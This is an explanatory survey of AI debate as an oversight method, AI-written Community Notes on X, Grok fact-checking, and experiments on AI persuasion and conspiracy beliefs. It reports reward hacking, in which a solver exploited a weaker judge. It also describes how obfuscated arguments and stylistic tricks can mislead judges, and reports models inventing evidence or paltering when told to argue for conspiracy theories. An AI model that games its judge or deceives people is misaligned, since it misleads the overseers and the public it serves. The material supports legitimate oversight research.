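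Language models were less reliable judges of the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This matters because developers would like to use AI judges for most training.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results with AI judges. In their tests on programming and logic problems, the single adviser defended the answer it had actually given, which made the comparison fairer. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, and made no difference in the other two.

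In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but anyone can test for both conditions before using a critic. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect.

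Extra rounds may still be useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Only the researchers had the answer key. When the solver trained alone, it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, an example of Goodhart's law.

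The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This matters because developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they don't know when to stop training. With an even weaker judge, the solver learned to exploit the judge sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

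### Arguments too long to check

In the prime-number example, B knew which half of the range was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a case where the opponent doesn't know where the error is. A dishonest debater can build an "obfuscated argument", with so many steps that the opponent can find the false one only by guessing. The opponent may be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to show the judge which step is false.

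One response is prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol that changes the rules of debate. One side breaks its claim into parts and the other estimates the probability that each part is true, so the second side no longer has to name the false part. Support for this protocol is so far mainly theoretical.

Another approach assumes that the judge will make mistakes and limits their effect. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these two errors together let a false claim survive one check at most 30% of the time, it would survive three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. But a person who misunderstands the subject may make the same mistake in every check, and then repeating the check would help much less.

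Michael and colleagues hope that a judge who can't follow an argument will at least remain unsure, but their judges weren't reliably that cautious. In debates between people, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

### Judges swayed by style

Even a short argument can mislead. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that a compelling lie may beat the right answer on questions such as where to eat or which policy is better.

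In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much style alone can change a judge's verdict. They wrote AI debates about who was guilty in short detective stories, then rewrote one side to use more words, more jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim designed to anchor the judge's opinion. Among 369 people, these changes moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was right or wrong. The results were too uncertain to establish the effect of each technique alone. The researchers kept only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an average attempt at manipulation would probably have a smaller effect.

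In a debate, the honest side can use the same tricks, but the verdict then depends partly on which side uses them better, and that has nothing to do with the truth. Limits on length are a more promising remedy. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but also cut some explanations that might have helped the judge. Votes by several judges may also help, but only if the judges don't all fall for the same tricks.

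### Debaters and judges who share an error

Many of these experiments used two copies of one model as debaters. If the model has learned something false, neither copy may know enough to expose it. Experiments that assign each debater an answer mostly hide this problem, because one debater always has to argue for the correct answer. In ordinary use, both debaters might give the same wrong answer, and there would be no debate.

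AI judges can have many errors in common. *SLMJury* (2026) combined small models into juries of three and found that the best jury scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that when copies of one model discussed a case as a panel, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often (25.8%) than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it (17.7%). The pattern was reversed in panels of different models.

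It makes sense to use debaters and judges from different companies, as the builders of AI forecasters do. This won't remove errors that every model has learned from the same books and websites. A critic that can search for new evidence or run a test is more likely to find those errors.

### Slow feedback

All these procedures are meant for questions without known answers, but researchers need questions with known answers to test whether they work. To make those answers hard for the judge to check, researchers hide a text from the judge or use a weaker model as the judge. Neither setup is quite like a person supervising an AI that reasons better than any human.

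The difficulty of checking answers is part of a wider objection to AI for epistemics. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each attempt immediately and developers can train models on the results. It has advanced more slowly in philosophy, long-range strategy and policy. An AI system may have read more about a field than any expert and still be unable to give an outsider a reliable assessment of a new paper. If this gap persists, AI will speed up the invention of powerful technologies more than it helps people decide what to do with them.

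Forethought answers that oversight methods should help most where feedback is poor. If people could spot-check an AI's argument, they could believe its well-supported claims about policy and remain sceptical of the rest. Models also learn something about these subjects in pre-training, and feedback from policy analysts or superforecasters might bring that knowledge out. The gap may also come from current training methods and narrow when developers find better ones.

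Recent evidence partly supports both sides. AI had caught up with top forecasters by 2026, which shows that its progress isn't limited to mathematics and programming. But forecasters get a score within months, so this also fits the view that progress depends on feedback. The mathematics experiment is more encouraging, because debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy that the solver lost by training without the answer key. A judge can confirm an error in a calculation much more easily than one in a theory of justice, though, and Elasky and colleagues say it is still only a hypothesis that their results extend to subjects that are harder to check. When people judged contested factual claims, debate produced modest gains. None of these experiments tested philosophy or long-range strategy.

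Researchers could test some of these harder subjects using "sandwiching", in which non-experts answer questions with AI help and experts then score the results. If debate brought lay judges closer to the conclusions of experienced policy analysts, that would be evidence against the objection. The design works only if the experts are right and mostly agree, which is reasonable to assume in parts of economics but not in most of philosophy.

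## Checking claims that circulate in public

People scroll past doubtful claims on social media in seconds, so a correction has to be short, arrive quickly and appear next to the claim. The best-known attempt to do this is Community Notes on X, where volunteers propose short notes with sources and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

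X, then called Twitter, launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, updated 2026) reports that about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note by June 2026. AI programs began writing notes alongside people in September 2025, and by June 2026 they were writing more than half of the notes X displayed. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have launched similar features.

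### From a request to a displayed note

Suppose a post shows a flooded airport and says that the photo is from this morning, when it is really from 2017. A note on it goes through four stages:

1. Readers who doubt the post request a note. X also counts weaker signs of doubt, such as someone replying "@grok is this true?" to ask X's AI assistant.
2. A volunteer or an AI writer drafts a note, which gives the real date and links to a news report from 2017.
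3. Other volunteers rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and can tick reasons such as "good sources" or "note not needed".
4. A program turns the ratings into a score. If the score reaches 0.40, the note appears under the post for everyone. If later ratings pull the score down, the note can disappear again.

*Request a Note* (2025) followed 98,685 posts on which readers had requested notes and found that the requests prompted top contributors to write notes on only 12% of them. Raters found those notes more helpful than others. Contributors tended to skip the political posts that requesters cared about.

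*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the extra rules for AI writers. A new AI writer has to pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes, including that the links work and that the notes stick to the claim without adding opinions. Its daily limit then depends on its "hit rate", the share of its notes that raters accept minus the share they reject. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. AI writers can't rate notes, so people still decide which ones appear.

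### How the scoring finds agreement

If X simply counted votes, the larger political side would decide. Suppose 18 left-leaning and 6 right-leaning people rate two notes:

| | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | Approval among all raters | Average of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 18 of 18 | 2 of 6 | 83% | 67% |
| Note B | 14 of 18 | 5 of 6 | 79% | 81% |

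Note A has more total approval, but Note B ranks higher if each side counts equally. Ranking content by the approval of people who usually disagree is called bridging, and some tools for group deliberation use it too.

X doesn't ask raters about their politics. It works out their viewpoints from their past ratings, using a model that Twitter staff introduced in 2022 (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, *Birdwatch*). The model predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, as a sum:

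rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A computer looks for the values that bring the predicted ratings closest to the real ones. Raters who like the same notes get similar viewpoint numbers, which in practice correspond closely to the political left and right.

In the example, let left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. Assume that they are all equally lenient and that the overall mean is 0.40. Note A's average rating is 1.00 on the left and 0.33 on the right, which gives two equations:

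- 0.40 + helpfulness − note's viewpoint = 1.00
- 0.40 + helpfulness + note's viewpoint = 0.33

Solving the equations for Note A gives a helpfulness of 0.27 and a viewpoint of −0.33. The same calculation for Note B gives a helpfulness of 0.41 and a viewpoint of 0.03. X would display B but not A, because in the model much of A's support is explained by the politics of the people who liked it.

The real model also has a penalty that pulls every value towards zero. In the 2022 version, the penalty was five times stronger for helpfulness than for viewpoints, so the model explained ratings by political viewpoint as far as it could, and a note's helpfulness score reflected only what was left. The penalty is the same size however many ratings a note has, so a good note with few ratings gets a low score. The program then removed raters whose judgments matched the provisional results less than 66%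 of the time, and ran again. This filters out careless raters, but also anyone who is often right when most others are wrong. X now uses several variants of the model, and 0.40 is still the threshold in the main ones.

In a survey Twitter ran in December 2021, users who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than users who saw no note. Notes chosen by a large majority vote reduced agreement by 22%. Twitter used that survey to pick the model, so a new survey in April 2022, which found a 26% reduction, gives a fairer estimate of the model's effect. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans. However, the surveys used only posts that someone had flagged as misleading, so they couldn't show whether notes help people tell accurate posts from misleading ones or only make them more sceptical.

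### Whether AI writes better notes than people

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched the web and X, and another decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The system skipped 29% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 7% for lack of evidence. It published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

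Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters all marked a larger share of the AI notes as helpful. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between individual notes and raters, AI notes scored about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale among centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about one point higher among right-leaning raters.

Despite their better ratings, only 13.1% of the AI notes were displayed, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. The main reason seems to be timing. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write notes at any time. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI notes. The human notes had more time to collect ratings, with a median of 51 against 22 for the AI notes, and the scoring penalises notes with few ratings.

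Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had a small lead, averaging 0.21 to the human notes' 0.18, and the remaining difference in display rates could have been due to chance. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time. When their ratings differed, they preferred the AI note 54% of the time.

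The reasons that raters ticked suggest that AI notes led because raters were more likely to credit them with good sources and less likely to call them biased. But raters called the two kinds of note incorrect about equally often, and they were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed.

Li and Bakker's trial compared AI and human notes on the same posts, which makes it better evidence about the quality of the writing than a comparison across different posts. It shows a modest advantage for AI. A study of all AI writers, R Street's think-tank report *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), seems to contradict the trial's result on display rates. In public data from September 2025 to March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of the 31,464 AI notes but only 8.9% of the human ones. However, volunteers can write about obscure posts that few people will ever rate, whereas AI writers choose from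 posts that readers have already questioned. On the posts in the trial, X displayed human notes about twice as often as it displayed human notes in general.

R Street also found that, among notes that received a final verdict, raters accepted 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. From this it estimates that about 6,200 of the 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would be displayed if enough people rated them. That assumes these notes are as good as those that received a verdict, but raters may have ignored some of them because they were weak or unimportant.

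Both studies found that AI writers are poor at judging when a post doesn't need a note. In R Street's data, raters complained that the note wasn't needed in about half of their unfavourable ratings of AI notes. One note correctly explained where a meme character came from, although the post was only a joke. R Street estimates that raters spent about 6,900 hours reading AI notes that they considered unnecessary.

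### The platform's own AI writer

AI's share of visible notes grew quickly. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that a bot with the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes between the start of September and 18 November 2025, more than any other contributor. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator.

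The largest of these writers, "Community Writer", belongs to the platform. It produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes between 2 and 29 June 2026, while using only 22% of raters' ratings. Miller and colleagues, six members of the Community Notes team at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, published these figures in September 2026. They were assessing their own product, but the writer's code and the data on notes are public, so outsiders can check much of the work.

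The Community Writer is very selective. These are its results for the largest feed, which includes posts with only one weak sign of doubt:

| Stage | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts in the feed over 28 days | 682,889 |
| A model predicts that a note could reach display | 116,649 |
| The writer drafts a note | 76,787 |
| A note passes the checks and goes to raters | 8,981 |
| X displays the note | 946 |

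The prediction in the second row uses the post's content, its audience and its author's history. Two versions of Grok, one with extra training on notes that people found helpful, then research the post and draft notes. Other models reject weak drafts, for example by comparing screenshots to check that a photo in the post matches the one in the cited source. Once rating begins, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it is likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

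X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before it allowed AI writers, though other changes to the system may have contributed. AI and human writers often covered different posts. Of the posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had proposals only from AI writers and 30% had proposals only from humans.

Miller and colleagues infer from the missing human proposals that people saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. Some of those people might have written a note if the AI hadn't been first. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote about a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time. R Street found that the number of human notes held fairly steady until March 2026, which suggests that AI hadn't driven many writers away by then. But Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that people now contribute far fewer of the displayed notes than they did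 at the peak.

Raters can only approve notes that someone has proposed, so the company that runs the largest writer has a lot of influence over which claims get checked, even if every note is fair. Outside developers can compete, but only 19 AI accounts were still active in June, and some of those belonged to the Community Writer itself. If the Community Writer's early lead discouraged better competitors, that would be a form of trust lock-in, where people go on relying on a tool because its early adoption keeps better ones out.

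### Notes that people and AI write together

In February 2026, X began testing a way for people and AI to write Community Notes together. When a top contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a "collaborative note", and volunteers rate it and suggest changes, after which Grok can write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions written up to 5 May, on 10,600 posts.

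Grok used 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source but only 1% of those that expressed a moral or personal opinion. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable. Even so, the final notes scored higher on average than the first drafts, and notes revised more times improved more. Suggestions from people with strongly partisan rating histories led to smaller improvements.

Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes were displayed, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of notes written by people alone. If the 1.8% counts every version separately, the rate per post would still be at most about 3%. The main problem was a shortage of raters. The median was five raters for collaborative notes, even counting everyone who rated any version, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Each revision counts as a new note and has to collect ratings again, but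 only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second.

De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings forward and reminding raters to return. The posts themselves may also explain part of the gap. About three-quarters had no other note, perhaps because they were hard to check or few people cared about them.

### Approval is not accuracy

The scoring model doesn't check notes against evidence, so a note that both sides approve can still be wrong. The best evidence that displayed notes are accurate comes from a 2024 study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. The result is encouraging, but the study predates AI writers and covers a subject with many authoritative sources. Accuracy may be lower for breaking news or claims about a politician's motives.

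*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the scoring program with simulated ratings. The results were highly sensitive to rater bias, such as marking down notes that go against the rater's politics. This bias could keep helpful notes from appearing and let unhelpful ones through. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) looked at real notes and found that 30.2% of those displayed later disappeared, with notes on politics and health more likely to do so. Some may have disappeared because raters found a mistake, and others because more partisan raters arrived.

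AI writers add a Goodhart's law risk, because optimizing for approval can make it a worse measure of accuracy. The Community Writer learns from past approval and needs approval to keep its daily quota. The easiest way to succeed may be to choose claims that both sides are happy to see corrected, and to delete a true but unwelcome note after a few bad ratings. So far, AI writers haven't simply avoided politics. In R Street's data, 15.8% of their political notes reached display, compared with 5.7% of human ones. But Miller and colleagues measured success by display, views, speed and use of raters' time, and didn't independently check whether the notes were true. Experts could do this by grading a random sample of AI notes, including those that were never displayed.

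### Scarce raters and departing volunteers

X displays only about 10% of Community Notes. Of those written since January 2024, 87% never got past the status "needs more ratings", according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. Despite the name, some of these notes have plenty of ratings, but mostly from one side. In June 2026, 54% of the notes with this status had fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for display. More raters would help those notes, but many of the others are stuck because people disagree about them.

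More AI notes could worsen the shortage of raters, since only people can rate them. But AI notes use raters' time more efficiently. R Street calculates that people gave 304 ratings for each AI note that X displayed and 908 for each human one, though part of this difference is probably because AI and human writers choose different posts.

The wait for ratings also limits what a correction can do, because a note can't undo earlier sharing. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. In R Street's data, the median wait for notes that got a verdict was about six hours, whether a person or an AI wrote them. The median post was already about three hours old when it entered the largest feed for AI writers.

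The system also depends on unpaid volunteers, who are leaving sooner than they used to. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. New contributors have replaced many of those who left, but the programme can't keep growing by adding countries because X has already opened it to all users.

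Most writers never see their notes published, which may be one reason they stop contributing. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested this by comparing new writers whose first note scored just above the 0.40 needed for publication with those whose first note fell just short. The two groups should be similar apart from publication. Those with a published note were 9.6 percentage points more likely to write another, but the confidence interval ran from −3.3 to 23.5, so publication may have made no difference. People probably contribute for other reasons as well, since the number of contributors fell only to 57% of its usual level when a fault hid all notes on X in May 2025.

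### Asking a single assistant

Many people on X reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" instead of waiting for a note, and get an answer from one AI system, usually within minutes. *@Grok Is This True?* analyses 1,671,841 English-language requests made between February and September 2025 to Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant with an account on X. Fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

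When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 53% of the time, and in 14% of cases one called the claim true while the other called it false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers could use directly did about as well as the fact-checkers, so the Grok bot on X performed worse than its underlying technology could.

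An assistant is least reliable when news is moving fast. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the disinformation researchers at DFRLab, tested this on the first days of the fighting that June. Grok had trouble verifying facts that others had already confirmed, analysing fake images and avoiding unsupported claims, according to Arab News' *Grok shows ‘flaws’ in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*. Current models are much stronger, but they too may be asked about events before reliable reports exist.

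If people believe an assistant's verdicts, correct ones help them tell true posts from false ones, but wrongly calling a true post false makes them worse at it. *@Grok Is This True?* also includes an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate on average, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines, which didn't happen with Perplexity. On X, Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. If people choose a fact-checker that they associate with their own side, its corrections may not reach those who distrust it most.

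A Community Note appears only if people with different views support it. An AI assistant's answers need no such approval, and its owner can change how it answers everyone at once. In 2025, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" for an unprompted response about South Africa from its assistant, Grok. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, also publicly criticised Grok for citing a media watchdog that he was suing.

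The two systems also compete for users. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study which found that activity on Community Notes fell when X introduced Grok. If people ask Grok instead of writing or rating notes, they get a faster answer, but fewer volunteers are left to produce notes, which are slower but more widely accepted. Their questions can still help note writers, because a post that many people ask Grok about probably needs checking, whatever Grok replies. Indicator runs a public tracker of such posts for this reason.

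## Correcting mistaken beliefs through conversation

A Community Note is short and the same for every reader. Someone who believes that NASA faked the Moon landings usually has particular reasons, which a general note may not address. An AI system can ask for those reasons and reply to each one. Experiments on this mostly follow the same steps:

1. A participant describes a conspiracy theory they find convincing and the evidence for it.
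2. An AI system condenses the description into one statement. The participant rates their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
3. The AI, which has the participant's reasons, argues against the theory over several rounds of messages. A control group talks with it about something unrelated.
4. The participant rates the statement again.
5. The researchers ask for another rating weeks or months later.

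Costello, Pennycook and Rand published the first well-known results in 2024, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They studied 2,190 conspiracy believers who talked with GPT-4 Turbo. After about eight minutes of conversation, belief fell by 21% in the first experiment and 19% in the second, compared with 1% and 3% in the control groups. Ten days and two months after the first experiment, belief had not changed significantly from its level just after the conversation.

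Most participants still leaned towards their theory. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed it with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief fell by about 6 points among people who considered the theory extremely important to how they saw the world, compared with average falls of 17 and 12 points in the two experiments.

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested the method on beliefs deeply rooted in prejudice in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Among 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13 points more than a conversation about working from home. It also lowered belief by 9 points more than simply stating that the belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, so the arguments had an effect beyond that of disapproval.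 The effect was weaker in the quarter of participants with the strongest antisemitic beliefs.

### What makes the conversations work

The evidence might be what changes people's minds, but so might the AI's patience, or its reputation for neutrality. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out. Their first experiment, with 1,290 believers, gave these results:

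| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original procedure | 10.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI must persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without facts, the AI still told participants that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. It made less than one specific factual claim per conversation on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction ruled out facts, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment can't show which of them matters most. The experiment could also have missed moderate effects, because it could reliably detect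 only changes that cut the fall in belief by more than half.

The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. A single message that addressed the participant's own reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for an unrelated conversation. A tool could therefore get much of the effect with one well-informed reply. A person with the same evidence might do as well, but few people could have it ready for whatever theory came up.

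### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

If factual claims change minds, false ones might work just as well. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, January 2026) reported three experiments with 2,724 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o argued for the theory with half of them and against it with the other half. A later version of the paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), added a fourth experiment with newer models, bringing the total to 3,996 people.

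The AI was allowed to invent evidence in every version below except one, which instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| AI system | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
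| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When allowed to lie, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at correcting them. Participants also rated its arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them. In the first experiment, their trust in AI rose more after GPT-4o misled them than after it corrected them. An assistant can also reinforce a mistaken belief without being told to, just by agreeing with its user.

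Everyone the first AI had tried to convince of a theory then learned that it might have used false information, and talked with a second AI that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The result is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good because the correction came immediately and the second AI had both the whole conversation and the first AI's instructions. Outside an experiment, someone who has been misled may never learn that they need a correction.

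Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its effect on belief by about two-thirds when it was assigned to argue for a theory, and left its effect roughly unchanged when it was assigned to argue against one. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support a theory, it didn't, and often presented evidence against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the other 85%, it argued for the theory, and its effect was 64% as large as without the instruction. The researchers treat this experiment as exploratory because they did not preregister it separately.

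### How true statements can mislead

An AI system limited to accurate claims can still mislead people by choosing which ones to mention. For example, it could tell someone that NASA no longer has its original tapes of the first Moon landing, that the flag in the footage seems to ripple, and that the United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union. All of this is true, but the system would be leaving out that broadcasters' recordings survive, that a horizontal rod held the flag out, and that laboratories in many countries have studied the rocks the astronauts brought back.

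Presenting only some of the true facts can reverse a listener's conclusion. Suppose three facts are each twice as likely if NASA faked the landings, and six others are each three times as likely if the landings were real. Assume the facts are independent and the listener starts out undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. Hearing only the first three facts, each of which would pass a fact-check, would move the odds of a fake to 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Hearing all nine would make the odds 8 to 729, a probability of about 1%.

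Psychologists use the term "paltering" for creating a false impression with true statements. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found signs of it in all three experiments with GPT-4o. In the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims for a theory were most accurate, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points respectively. A tool would therefore have to check each claim and also judge whether the argument as a whole leaves out evidence that would change the conclusion.

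### Political persuasion and accuracy

Unlike most conspiracy theories, political questions usually have some good arguments on both sides. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

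This persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When told to provide facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI combining every technique that increased persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% would be inaccurate. Across all conditions in the study, the AI made about 6 such claims per conversation on average, and 16% were inaccurate.

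The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of this strategy rather than the reason it works. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author on the study, suspects that a model pushed to produce more factual claims eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

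Waldron also describes experiments by Lin and colleagues on three elections, in which chatbots argued for one of the leading candidates. Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. One supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The US sample was 2,306 people, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opponents of a candidate about 10 points towards that candidate.

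As in the debunking experiments, the chatbots were much less persuasive when they couldn't use facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the ones supporting left-leaning candidates. The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, so that instruction doesn't guarantee equal accuracy on both sides.

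*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living or in competitions. The AI beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Practising against the AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and kept its replies to about 55 words, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. The AI's main advantage seems to be how much information it can produce in a short time.

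### Effects outside the survey

These studies all measured changes in what people told researchers. To test whether AI can also change what people do, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The money was real, but the conversations took place in a paid online study, and £1 is a small sum.

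How well AI changes attitudes may also be a poor guide to how well it changes behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI can get people to sign petitions and donate money. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues' summary, its effects on attitudes and behaviour may be unrelated, and conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to act.

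The effects on beliefs fade at different rates:

| Experiment | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | No significant loss |
| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic conspiracy theories | About 5 weeks | 49% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | UK political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
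| Lin and colleagues | Election candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | UK political issues | 5–10 months | 14% |

The percentages come from different methods. Among people who discussed antisemitic theories with the AI, average belief fell from 82 to 67 and had risen only to 70 five weeks later. The 49% estimate is lower than those figures suggest, mainly because belief also fell in the control group. In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9, which is the clearest reason not to assume that one conversation permanently changes someone's politics. The AI's effect still lasted better than that of the human persuaders, which was no longer detectable.

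A chatbot can only persuade people who are willing to talk to it. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out that voters meet many competing messages during a real campaign and can ignore the ones they dislike. Participants in the 2026 study of political opinions talked for a median of 14 minutes, which few campaigns could expect from a stranger. The total effect of AI persuasion may therefore depend more on how many people have these conversations, and how often, than on how convincing each one is.

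### Whether the truth has an advantage

People seem to be very poor at recognising false claims as they come up, an ability that would give the truth a natural advantage. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly linked to changes in opinion as accurate ones.

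Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found two advantages for the truth, even when the AI could lie. One was that arguing against a theory produced very large changes in belief more often than arguing for one. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory, while 7% moved that far towards one.

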